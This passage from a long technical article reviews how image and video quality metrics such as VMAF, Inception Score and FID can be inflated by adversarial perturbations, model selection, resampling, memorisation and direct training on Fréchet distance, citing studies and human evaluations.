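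Viewers preferred one kind of tone mapping, which redistributes brightness across the picture, to everything else, including the originals. The lowest-rated method combined gamma correction (another brightness adjustment) with sharpening. Both methods had raised VMAF by roughly 35 points on average, so for these two, the rise was almost useless for predicting whether people would like the result.

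Gamma correction plus sharpening also raised VMAF NEG, by up to 23.6% and by more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. NEG gives no credit for exceeding the original, but these videos had been compressed, which weakens detail and makes g smaller than 1. Sharpening before compression can probably make up some of that loss before g reaches the cap.

Netflix released a new version, VMAF v1, in June 2026. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, it turns the cap on by default, drops VIF and adds a colour feature. Netflix uses VMAF to choose a resolution for each bitrate, and Bampis and colleagues report that at low bitrates the old version tended to favour high resolutions with visible compression errors. They attribute this partly to DLM, which may be less sensitive to blockiness. If so, the old version left blockiness largely unpenalised, and Netflix could choose blocky video without anyone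 trying to cheat. The new version adds a feature for such impairments.

### Noise with a near-perfect Inception Score

VMAF compares a video with its original, so an attacker has to keep the two fairly similar. The Inception Score doesn't impose this limit because it doesn't compare images with originals. Barratt and Sharma illustrate the resulting problem with an example in which each image is reduced to a single number.

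Half of the real data come from class A, a bell curve centred on −1, and half from class B, centred on +1. Both curves have variance 2, so they overlap heavily. For a number x, the best possible classifier gives class B the probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). This probability is 73% at x = 1 and more than 99.99% at x = 10, although real data almost never reach 10.

With two classes, the highest possible score is 2. The real data score only about 1.2, because the classifier has low confidence on most of them. The highest-scoring generator outputs plus and minus infinity equally often, which gives the classifier full confidence every time and keeps the classes balanced. Less extreme generators also outscore the real data, such as one that samples uniformly between −100 and 100. A classifier is often most confident on inputs far outside the range of real data, and IS rewards a generator for producing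 them.

They then did the same with Inception. Their procedure starts with an image x, chooses a class j and repeats the step

x ← x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ p(y = j | x) )

The attack applies the fast gradient sign method in small steps toward a chosen class. It takes 100 steps with ε = 0.001, so no pixel value can move by more than 0.1 in total. The first image targets class 1, the second class 2, and so on up to class 1,000, after which the cycle repeats. As a result, Inception classifies each image with near certainty and the images are spread evenly across the classes, which are the only two properties IS measures.

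Images that started as random noise reached an Inception Score (IS) of 986.10 out of a possible 1,000. At the time, the best published scores were around 10.

Barratt and Sharma also altered samples from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The altered samples had an IS of about 900, though they looked no more natural than the originals. If IS were the effective number of classes in a set, these samples would show about 900 classes, but the GAN was trained on photographs of only ten. This result is more worrying than the one with noise, because someone who saw a few of these samples in a paper might not suspect that anything was wrong.

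When Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score (IS), they warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples. Barratt and Sharma added that researchers also optimise it weakly when they use it to choose models or decide when to stop training, but expected this to matter only if the field kept doing it for a long time.

Much smaller differences in how the score was computed could already affect published rankings. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two implementations of Inception v3 whose ImageNet accuracy was almost equal, at 77.2% and 77.7%. One gave an IS of 9.74 and the other 10.85. With one implementation, the score also fell from 9.91 to 9.09 when it was averaged over 200 small batches instead of computed on a single batch. Researchers can improve their reported results by choosing the setting that gives the higher score,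 without changing the images.

CIFAR-10 is also a poor fit for a judge trained on ImageNet. Barratt and Sharma measured Inception's uncertainty in bits, where 0 means certainty and about 10 means that all 1,000 classes seem equally likely. The average was 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random noise. By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. This is partly because ImageNet has many dog and cat breeds, so Inception spreads its probability over several classes when it sees a small picture of a cat.

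### Noise with a near-perfect FID

FID compares generated images with real ones, so extreme images should score badly. It also uses the mean and covariance of thousands of images, which an attacker can't easily control by changing just one. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) got around both obstacles by altering each fake image to imitate a real photograph.

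For each photograph x_r, they started from random noise and looked for

x_g = arg min over x of ‖ f(x) − f(x_r) ‖

where f(x) is the list of Inception features that FID uses. After 100 gradient steps, the image still looked like noise but had almost the same features as its photograph. If this holds for every pair, the two sets must have nearly the same mean and covariance, and FID must be low. The attacker never has to calculate FID at all.

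To give good photographs a bad FID, they instead moved each photograph's features as far as possible from their original values, while changing no pixel value by more than a limit ε. This increases the first term of FID, the distance between the means.

They attacked IS in a similar way. To get a high score, they altered each noise image to raise the probability of a randomly chosen class, much as Barratt and Sharma had done. To get a low score, they altered photographs until Inception gave no class a high probability.

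| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Photographs, ε = 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| Photographs, ε = 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimised noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

Each number comes from images made to attack that score. A limit of 0.01 is slightly larger than the 0.007 that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon, and people can't see the change. Yet by FID, the altered ImageNet photographs are thousands of times further from the originals than the altered noise is. At CIFAR-10 size, altered noise also has about eight times the IS of real photographs.

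For comparison, Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for held-out ImageNet photographs. The noise scores better, but the comparison favors it because the researchers scored it against the same photographs it was made to imitate.

These attacks establish only the worst case, since no research group would present noise as its generator's output, and generators don't normally get an individual photograph's features to copy. The attacks show that a low FID doesn't guarantee that the images depict anything, but they don't measure how often a trained generator gets a low FID for bad reasons. Less conspicuous manipulation is also possible, because a learned perturbation can lower the FID of a generator's ordinary output.

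### Attacks through a generator

Alfarra and colleagues also tested images that a generator could actually produce. They used StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. StyleGAN2 first turns its random input into an inner code w. Users can pull this code towards the average code w̄, a trick known as truncation:

w′ = αw + (1 − α)w̄

Setting α = 1 leaves the code unchanged. A smaller α makes the faces more typical, which usually removes artefacts but also reduces variety. The researchers found that images with α = 0.7 looked better than those with α = 1 or 1.3, but their FID was by far the worst, at 21.81 compared with 2.65 and 9.31 respectively.

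They treat this as a failure of FID. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because FID is also meant to penalise a loss of variety, which truncation causes. The result shows that FID is a poor guide to how good individual images look, but not that its score for the whole set is wrong.

They then searched for small changes to StyleGAN2's random input that would push the features of its images away from those of real photographs. With α = 1, FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68 and the faces had obvious artefacts. With α = 0.7, FID rose to 34.10 but the faces still looked good. The visibly damaged set therefore had a slightly better FID than the good-looking one, though the difference in variety may again explain this. The attack also shows that StyleGAN2 can produce badly damaged faces if someone chooses its inputs for that purpose, so using a generator limits the search less than one might hope.

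### A robust version of FID

To make FID harder to attack, Alfarra and colleagues kept the formula and replaced the network. Their R-FID uses an Inception network that they trained on adversarial examples:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

L is the classifier's loss and θ its weights. For each training image x with label y, the inner step finds the change δ, of size at most κ, that increases L the most. The outer step adjusts θ so that the network still gives the right label. One network was trained with κ = 64 and another with κ = 128.

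They repeated the attack on photographs against the new networks. With ε = 0.01, it raised R-FID on ImageNet to 21.0 for κ = 64 and 4.5 for κ = 128, compared with 7,929 for ordinary FID. With ε = 0.03, R-FID reached 657.9 and 264.6. When they allowed larger changes, the altered images contained patterns that people could recognise. R-FID also rose steadily when they added ordinary noise or blur to photographs.

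The attack through StyleGAN2's input gave a less clear result. With α = 1 and κ = 128, R-FID rose 43%, from 113.8 to 162.8, while ordinary FID rose about twelvefold. But R-FID started from a much higher value, and its absolute increase of 49 was larger than FID's 29. The two scores use different feature spaces, so neither the relative nor the absolute increases show which is more robust.

Raising R-FID did require more visible damage to the faces, which had far more artefacts than those from the attack on ordinary FID. Without an attack, however, the κ = 64 version gave a lower (better) score to α = 1 (88.1) than to α = 0.7 (98.3), as FID does. Adversarial training didn't remove the disagreement over truncation, as one would expect if that disagreement is mostly about variety.

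The main experiments on R-FID test attacks meant to worsen the score. A generator that exploits the score would instead produce bad images with a low R-FID, so resistance to the first attack is only indirect evidence of resistance to the second. Alfarra and colleagues also point out that they changed only the network, so R-FID still compares just means and covariances.

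## Audits of published FID results and of an open competition

Even if nobody attacks FID, researchers who keep the models with the lowest FID also favour models that it happens to overrate. Barratt and Sharma had warned of the same problem with the Inception Score. Several groups have since checked published models and contest entries to find out how much this happens.

### How selection favours overrated models

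Suppose a model's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If the best-scoring model is 4 points above average, we should expect 2 of those points to be quality and 2 to be error. The winner is probably a good model, but its score overstates its quality. This happens even if nobody knows what the errors are.

Researchers select in this way when they use early stopping to choose a checkpoint from a training run, and when they tune settings such as truncation. Publication also selects among methods, often on small differences. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *On Training Sample Memorization* that papers commonly claim a new state of the art with an improvement of less than 5%.

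Random variation explains little of the error in FID. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) evaluated one face generator ten times with different random seeds and got an average FID of 5.30, with a standard deviation of 0.04. But replacing TensorFlow's copy of Inception with PyTorch's lowered the same generator's FID to 3.69, an apparent improvement of 30%. Using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each raised it to 11.65. Repeating the evaluation doesn't remove errors like these, or errors that favour one type of model, so selecting models by FID can keep rewarding them.

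Audits of this kind examine models that people built for ordinary purposes, so they can reveal errors that occur in practice, but they rarely reveal what the builders intended. Published models also tend to differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one has a better FID than its image quality justifies.

### Why FID depends on ImageNet classes

FID takes its features from the layer just before Inception's final classification. The network turns these features f into class scores by calculating only Wf + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Training optimized the features only for telling ImageNet's classes apart, so they needn't record anything that doesn't help with that. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance from the class scores instead, the results correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID across snapshots of a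 generator saved during training.

This is a problem for face generators, because ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Inception still has to assign each portrait to some class, and it often picks an accessory such as a bow tie or a seat belt. To find which parts of a picture affect FID most, the researchers added one generated face to a set of 49,999 others and used gradients to trace its influence. The most influential regions were mostly outside the face, where the object named by Inception's top class would be. As a check, they added noise to one half of each image at a time, and FID rose more when the noise was in the more influential half.

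### Lowering FID without changing any image

If Inception labels 4% of real portraits "bow tie" but only 2% of generated ones, picking bow-tie images twice as often from a large pool of generated portraits removes the difference without changing any image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this with images from StyleGAN2, selecting them so that each class was Inception's top prediction for as many images as in the real data. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70 for faces, and by 8% to 11% on all five datasets they tried.

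They then gave each image in a pool of 250,000 a weight wᵢ and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to

minimise over w: FID( real images, generated images weighted by w )

In the formula, the mean for the generated images becomes Σwᵢfᵢ / Σwᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature list of image i, and the covariance changes in the same way. They used the final weights as probabilities to draw 50,000 images. To check the result, they recalculated the Fréchet distance with three other networks: ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels; and CLIP.

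| Generated images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

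The researchers saw no clear difference in the pictures despite the large improvement of 60%. Images with high weights and images with low weights had visible flaws about equally often, so the method had not just removed the bad ones. ResNet-50 was a poor held-out judge because it had been trained on the same classes as Inception. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same features as FID with a different formula, was no help either, because it also improved, falling by 87.5% for faces.

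Some real portraits contain bow ties, so a set of images with the right share of them is closer to the real data. The small drops with CLIP may reflect this, but it can't justify a drop of two thirds in a number that people read as image quality.

In a further test, the researchers recorded only the N classes that Inception ranked highest for each image, and chose weights to match how often these classes occurred, alone and together, in the real data. FID fell quickly as N grew, while the CLIP-based distance hardly changed. Matching classes from the middle of Inception's ranking had much less effect. Much of FID therefore depends on a few top classes per image, many of them irrelevant to the image's subject.

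### The Projected FastGAN case

Adjusting weights to reduce FID is still a mild but deliberate attack. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found that the same thing had happened by accident in Projected FastGAN. Its discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so the generator might learn to reproduce whatever ImageNet classifiers respond to.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on faces. The two had almost the same FID, at 5.28 and 5.30 respectively. Their recall, an estimate of how much of the variety in real images a generator covers, was also nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.46. But Projected FastGAN's faces were more often distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was 4.67, compared with 2.76 for StyleGAN2.

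The inventors of this type of GAN had themselves reported a human study in which its faces were rated worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the discriminator into the generator. Their resampling results make this plausible, but the two models also have different generators, so the comparison doesn't prove that EfficientNet was the cause. A cleaner test would train the same generator with and without ImageNet features in its discriminator.

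### Training classifiers on generated images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested generators by replacing every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class and training a new classifier on the result. They called the classifier's accuracy on real photographs the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator had captured the real data, the classifier should be about as accurate as one trained on photographs.

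BigGAN-deep, then the leading GAN, had an FID of 4.22 at a resolution of 128 × 128, not far from the 1.61 of real images. But a classifier trained on its images was right only 40.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for one trained on photographs. HAM, a generator of a different type, had a much worse FID of 46.05, yet a classifier trained on its images was right 54.1% of the time.

The results at 256 × 256 were similar. VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into codes and learns to generate new codes, replaced HAM. BigGAN-deep truncates by redrawing extreme values of its random input, and lower settings again give cleaner but less varied images.

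| Training images | FID | IS | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2.47 | 332 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 339 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 215 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 109 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 43 | 54.8% |
| Photographs compressed by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 204 | 69.9% |

Tuning BigGAN-deep for the highest IS would lead to a truncation of 0.2. Images generated at that setting beat real photographs on IS, but they have so little variety that they are almost useless for training a classifier. Tuning for FID would do much less harm, since the setting with the best FID has a CAS only 3.6 points below the highest.

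FID does worse when it compares different types of generator. The compressed photographs in the last row look nearly identical to the originals, yet their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0. A classifier trained on the compressed photographs was right 69.9% of the time, and one trained on the GAN's images only 39.1%. Ravuri and Vinyals also found failures in individual classes that a single score for the whole set did not reveal. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images never recognised a real photograph from four classes, including balloons and spatulas.

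CAS measures how useful images are for training a classifier rather than how good they look. In a separate test, low-truncation images did badly as a replacement for photographs but slightly improved a classifier when added to the photographs. CAS also doesn't penalize copying, so a generator that only reproduced its training images would get a perfect score.

### Comparing FID with human judgments

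In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants to evaluate 41 generators trained on four datasets. Participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. Each generator's score is the human error rate, or the share of wrong answers, so generators that produce more realistic images score higher.

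Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three of the four datasets and roughly tied with GANs on the fourth, a dataset of faces. Yet GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common scores based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results.

The researchers used each generator at the checkpoint and settings that gave its lowest FID. This may have weakened the correlation, because models selected for low FID differ less in FID than models in general. But it doesn't explain why the same Fréchet formula agreed much better with people when it used features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2. They chose it after comparing several networks on the same human data, so its agreement with people could be a little lower on new models.

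FID is also meant to measure variety, which the participants could not judge from single images. To check whether this explained the disagreement, the researchers calculated the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different images in a set, within each class. GigaGAN's variety was further from that of real images than most diffusion models' variety, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. Lack of variety therefore can't be the main reason for the diffusion models' worse FID.

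Ravuri and Vinyals had already concluded in 2019 that FID was unfair to generators other than GANs. Inception may respond more to the kinds of flaws that other generators produce, or years of selecting GANs by FID may have favoured designs that suit Inception. These audits can't separate the two explanations, because GANs work differently from the other generators and researchers had also spent longer tuning them for FID.

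### The dog-image competition

In 2019, the contest platform Kaggle ran a competition to generate pictures of dogs. Entrants got 20,579 dog photographs from ImageNet and had to submit programs that produced 10,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels within nine hours on one graphics card. The programs had no internet access, so they couldn't download more photographs or trained models. The top five teams won $2,000 each. In total, 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions.

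The organisers expected people to cheat by copying the training photographs, since copies get an excellent FID. Bai and colleagues therefore added a penalty. They first calculated the memorisation distance

s = average over generated images g of [ min over training images t of ( 1 − |cos(g, t)| ) ]

where cos(g, t) is the cosine similarity of the two images' features. If every generated image has the same features as some training image, s is 0. The final score, Memorization-Informed FID (MiFID), is

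MiFID = FID / s if s is below a threshold τ, and MiFID = FID otherwise

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose τ is 0.25 and two entries both have an FID of 20. An entry with s = 0.3 keeps its score of 20, while one with s = 0.1 gets 200, which is much worse.

During the competition, entrants saw a public score based on Inception. The final ranking used a private score based on a different ImageNet classifier, NASNet, and on extra dog photographs that the entrants didn't have, so NASNet served as a held-out judge. The organisers chose NASNet and set τ after looking at which network best separated copied images from new ones.

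They also read the code of the top 1,000 submissions. Almost all the entries they removed had copied training images on purpose, in one of several ways:

- Some programs cropped, blended or distorted the photographs, or added noise to them.
- Others compressed and restored them, which changed them just enough to avoid the penalty.
- Supervised models learned to turn each of 20,579 inputs into one particular photograph.
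- "Memorization GANs" did the same thing but looked like ordinary GANs. Their makers first trained the discriminator only on the real photographs, until it could recognise membership of the training set. They then froze it and trained the generator against it.

The memorization GANs scored so well that people argued for a long time about whether to allow them. The organisers finally banned them.

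Entries that copied dog photographs got very low FIDs with both Inception and NASNet, so replacing the network did not expose them. Both scores compare the generated images with dog photographs, and copies match well in either feature space. The penalty caught most of the offenders and cut code review time by a factor of about five, but it also flagged some honest entries, whose makers could appeal. The code showed intent, which usually can't be determined from images and scores.

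Bai and colleagues also suspect widespread accidental copying. Among 500 entries that passed the review, the correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95, so models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training set. They admit that some correlation is expected, because better dog pictures are also more similar to real dogs. They argue that it should disappear among the top 100 entries, where people can hardly see differences in quality, but it persisted. However, their own samples get visibly worse between rank 1 and rank 100.

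A better test would compare the generated images' distance to training photographs with their distance to photographs the model never saw. Stein and colleagues did this for two other memorisation scores on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same values for both sets of photographs, so the scores were mostly measuring something other than memorisation. They found exact copies from most CIFAR-10 generators by comparing pixels, but no conclusive evidence of such copies on the three larger datasets. Accidental copying does happen, but the correlation in the dog competition doesn't show how common it was there.

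The competition also showed how much a ranking can depend on the judge. The FIDs from the two networks had a rank correlation of 0.94, but among the top 500 honest entries, the average change in rank was 95 places, and the two top fives had only one entry in common. FID could tell good entries from bad ones but was a poor way to pick a winner. Bai and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to the choice of network, although the extra dog photographs may have contributed.

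### When better images get a worse FID

In most text-to-image diffusion models, image quality depends partly on guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image, and on the number of steps, which controls how gradually the model removes noise. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5, using COCO, a varied collection of captioned photographs, as the real data. Raising either setting improved the average score from ImageReward, a preference model, but made FID worse.

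ImageReward is a learned judge, so it could be wrong. But more steps also reduce the numerical error in each image, which is a separate reason to expect better images. For guidance, Stein and colleagues found that people had more trouble telling another diffusion model's images from real ones when guidance was strong. The model's average Vendi score within a class, which measures variety, also fell from 14.2 to 5.6, so part of the increase in FID under guidance may reflect a real loss of variety.

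To find out where the increase comes from when the number of steps rises, Lee and Kim split FID into parts. For a direction w in feature space, they define

FD(w) = average over real x of ( w · (x − T(x)) )²

where T is the cheapest way to move the bell-shaped distribution fitted to the real features onto the one fitted to the generated features. The values for 2,048 perpendicular directions add up exactly to FID. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. The first differs by 1 in both its mean and its standard deviation, so it contributes 1 + 1 = 2. The second differs only by 0.5 in its mean and contributes 0.25. FID is then 2.25, and 89% of it comes from the first feature.

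With 50 steps, Stable Diffusion had an FID of 14.6, and one direction accounted for 24% of it. The researchers used CLIP to interpret this direction. It mostly ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were toward the simple end. Going from 15 to 50 steps moved them further in that direction, which accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID. This description is only approximate, since a direction built directly from the concept of simple composition accounted for about two fifths of the increase.

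FID correctly showed that the images had become less like COCO, but it is a mistake to treat that as a loss of quality. An earlier study of the same model, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026), made the comparison with six sets of real images. More steps made FID worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, but better on two sets of faces. The effect still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak replaced Inception with DINOv2, as Stein and colleagues recommend, so that change doesn't solve this problem.

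Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had talked with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, and on that basis wrote that FID improvements from tuning generally do lead to better images. The two findings are easier to reconcile if much of that experience came from datasets with a single kind of subject, such as faces, where more steps improve both FID and the images.

The reversal matters most for faster samplers, which produce an image in fewer steps or with less computation per step. Researchers usually accept one if its FID is no worse than the slow method's. But on COCO, just using fewer steps improves FID while making the images worse, so a faster sampler could pass this test because it degrades the images.

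## Generators trained directly on Fréchet distance

Training a generator on FID optimizes the score much more strongly than choosing models by it, because every training step adjusts the generator's weights to lower the score. Whether this improves the images or exploits the score depends on the state of the generator and on the network that supplies the features.

### Making FID cheap to differentiate

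Every term in FID's formula has a gradient, so the main obstacle to training on it was computing time. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) measured about 20 seconds for one evaluation with 10,000 generated images. Half of that time was spent computing the Inception features, and the other half computing the term Tr((Σ₁Σ₂)^½), which needs the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Using only 128 generated images cuts the time for the features to 0.1 seconds but doesn't reduce the time for the square root.

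Their method, FastFID, avoids the large table. A covariance estimated from 128 images can be written as Σ₂ = CCᵀ, where C has only 128 columns, one per image. The large table Σ₁Σ₂ then has the same nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a table stretches space in its main directions) as the much smaller 128 × 128 table

M = CᵀΣ₁C

The term we need is the sum of the square roots of M's eigenvalues. Suppose there are two features, which vary independently in real images with variances 4 and 3, and C has a single column, (1, 2). Then M is the number 1² × 4 + 2² × 3 = 16, and the term is √16 = 4. This method is exact, and for a batch of 128 images it cut the time per training step from 12.15 to 0.23 seconds, which saves almost 14 days over 100,000 steps.

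*Fast Fréchet Inception Distance* (Mathiasen, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, proposed using the method to evaluate generators during training and to make adversarial examples against FID. The revised version used it to train generators.

### Three GANs and a dog without a head

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took three existing GANs and added FID to the generator's usual loss, scaled to match the size of the discriminator's term. FID on validation images fell from 21.81 to 11.48 for SNGAN on CIFAR-10, from 15.67 to 11.03 for DCGAN on celebrity faces, and from 129.48 to 97.64 for SAGAN on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SNGAN's new score was better than those of two newer designs, SAGAN (13.4) and BigGAN (14.73).

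To test whether training on FID also improves the images, the researchers discarded a trained BigGAN's discriminator, trained the generator further on FID alone and tracked how 64 images changed. All 64 changed visibly, so the generator was doing more than making the invisible changes typical of adversarial examples. One image showed a bird without a beak, and in every repetition the generator added something like a beak. Another showed a dog without a head, and the generator added ears, eyes or a whole head.

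Some of the generated dogs ended up with two heads. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj explain this with the first term of FID, which compares average features. Suppose one feature counts heads, with an average of 1 in real dog pictures and 0.8 in generated ones. Adding a head to every fifth generated picture closes the gap, even if the dogs in those pictures already have heads. The covariance term is also lower when heads and eyes appear together as often as they do in photographs, which may be why the additions often made sense.

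Two other experiments went worse. Glow, a different type of generator with no discriminator, produced unrealistic artefacts when the researchers trained it on FID along with its usual loss. SNGAN also produced them when the researchers removed its discriminator after 1,000 steps. They suspect that a discriminator normally learns to detect such artefacts and penalises them. BigGAN had no discriminator either, but it had already trained for 100,000 steps, and the researchers let FID change only the first two layers of the generator. That probably left it less able to produce new artefacts in fine texture.

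They recommended that researchers label any model trained on FID, because comparing its FID with that of other models is no longer fair.

### Why a batch is too small

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj concluded that 128 images per step were enough for training, but Yang and colleagues found that even 1,024 were too few for a stronger generator. They worked mainly with the one-step generator pMF-B. When they estimated the mean and covariance of its images from the current batch alone, training worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

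A small batch makes the score noisy, and it also favours the wrong generator. Take one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and a generator with the right mean and standard deviation σ. If each batch has only two images and both distributions are bell curves, the average loss is about

1.5σ² − 1.6σ + 1

A perfect generator (σ = 1) scores 0.90. One with σ = 0.53 scores 0.58, so training would remove almost half the variety. A batch of 1,024 images is large enough for one feature but not for the covariance of 2,048 features, because the images in it can vary in at most 1,023 independent directions. The older GANs had so much room for improvement that even a poor estimate probably pointed in roughly the right direction.

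The method of Yang and colleagues, FD-loss, uses many images to estimate the statistics but only a few to compute the gradient. Each training step has four parts:

1. The generator makes 1,024 images and Inception computes their features.
2. The program adds these to a queue holding the features of, for example, the last 50,000 images, and drops the oldest.
3. It calculates the mean and covariance of the whole queue and their Fréchet distance from the stored mean and covariance of the real images.
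4. The gradient flows back through the newest 1,024 images only. The older features count as fixed numbers.

Before the first step, the original generator fills the queue. Real images play no part after someone has calculated their mean and covariance once.

A moving average can replace the queue:

μ_new = β · μ_old + (1 − β) · μ_batch

The program updates the average product of each pair of features in the same way, and calculates the covariance from the two averages. With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% to the estimate, and the program stores only the averages. This version reached an FID of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a queue of 50,000.

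Longer queues did worse, with an FID of 1.22 at 500,000 images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to old features that no longer resemble what the generator makes. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because a batch in the moving average with β = 0.999 is on average about 1,000 steps old, compared with about 250 in the long queue.

### One generator trained on different feature spaces

FD-loss works with any network's features, so the researchers could train the same generator on different judges. They needed a way to compare distances across networks, because the raw values differ enormously. For a network φ, they define

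FDr_φ = FD_φ( generated, training ) ÷ FD_φ( validation, training )

where "training" and "validation" are the two sets of real ImageNet photographs. The untrained pMF-B has a Fréchet distance of 130.6 in CLIP's feature space and validation photographs have 5.6, so its ratio is about 23.3. FDr6 is the plain average of this ratio over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. ConvNeXt is a newer network of the same broad type as Inception, MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP learned to match images to text, as CLIP did.

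| pMF-B trained on | FID | FDr6 | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

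Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID, where lower is better, yet Yang and colleagues found that the resulting images had better object structure than those from the generator with an FID of 0.81.

FDr6 isn't a fully held-out judge, because it includes the network used in training. In the SigLIP run, more than half of FDr6's fall from 13.70 to 5.85 came from SigLIP's own ratio, which went from 31.03 to 3.61. The average over the other five networks still fell by 38% in the SigLIP run and by 20% in the Inception run. No run in the table used CLIP for training, and the CLIP ratio also favours SigLIP. But CLIP and SigLIP learned in similar ways, so CLIP may share some of SigLIP's errors.

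Among the other networks, which run scored better depends on the network. DINOv2's ratio fell further with SigLIP training, while MAE's fell slightly further with Inception training. ConvNeXt's ratio improved from 1.93 to 1.26 with Inception training but worsened to 2.69 with SigLIP training. Since SigLIP and CLIP supply about two thirds of the original FDr6, the average mostly follows those two.

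Adding Inception to SigLIP brought FID back down to 0.89 with almost no change in FDr6. A generator with a low FID can therefore produce better images, but FID alone can't distinguish this generator from the one trained only on Inception.

### Real photographs that score worse than generated images

The validation photographs have an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score lower, which, taken literally, would mean their images are more realistic than photographs. BAR-L, for example, scores 1.01 without any training on FID, and the best generators trained on Inception features reach 0.72.

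Generated images can get a lower FID than real validation photographs because FID measures distance from the training photographs. The validation photographs are a separate collection, and nobody adjusted them to have the same mean and covariance as the training set. Researchers have spent years choosing generators that match those two statistics, and FD-loss trains generators to match them directly. An FID below 1.68 means that the generated images match the training statistics more closely than new photographs do, but it isn't evidence that they look more real.

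Yang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to Inception being an old network that captures only some aspects of an image, but newer networks can have it too. Their best generator, a larger version called pMF-H, was trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE and got an FDr6 of 1.89. It scored better than real photographs on three of the six networks, with a ratio of 0.35 for MAE, even lower than its 0.46 for Inception, and 0.57 for ConvNeXt, which was not used in training. Its ratio was 2.46 for SigLIP and 5.77 for CLIP.

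FDr6 could therefore be exploited too, which is partly why the researchers ran their human study. Voters saw two 3 × 3 grids of images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or declared a tie. One part of the study compared images that a generator produced from the same noise before and after training with FD-loss. Voters preferred the version trained with FD-loss for all three families of generator. The other part compared generated images with real photographs, and voters preferred the photographs even to images from pMF-H, the best-liked generator.

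The votes show that training on Fréchet distance can improve images in ways that people notice. All the trained generators in the study used SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so the claim that SigLIP alone gives better pictures than Inception alone is based only on the researchers' inspection of the samples and on evaluations with other networks.

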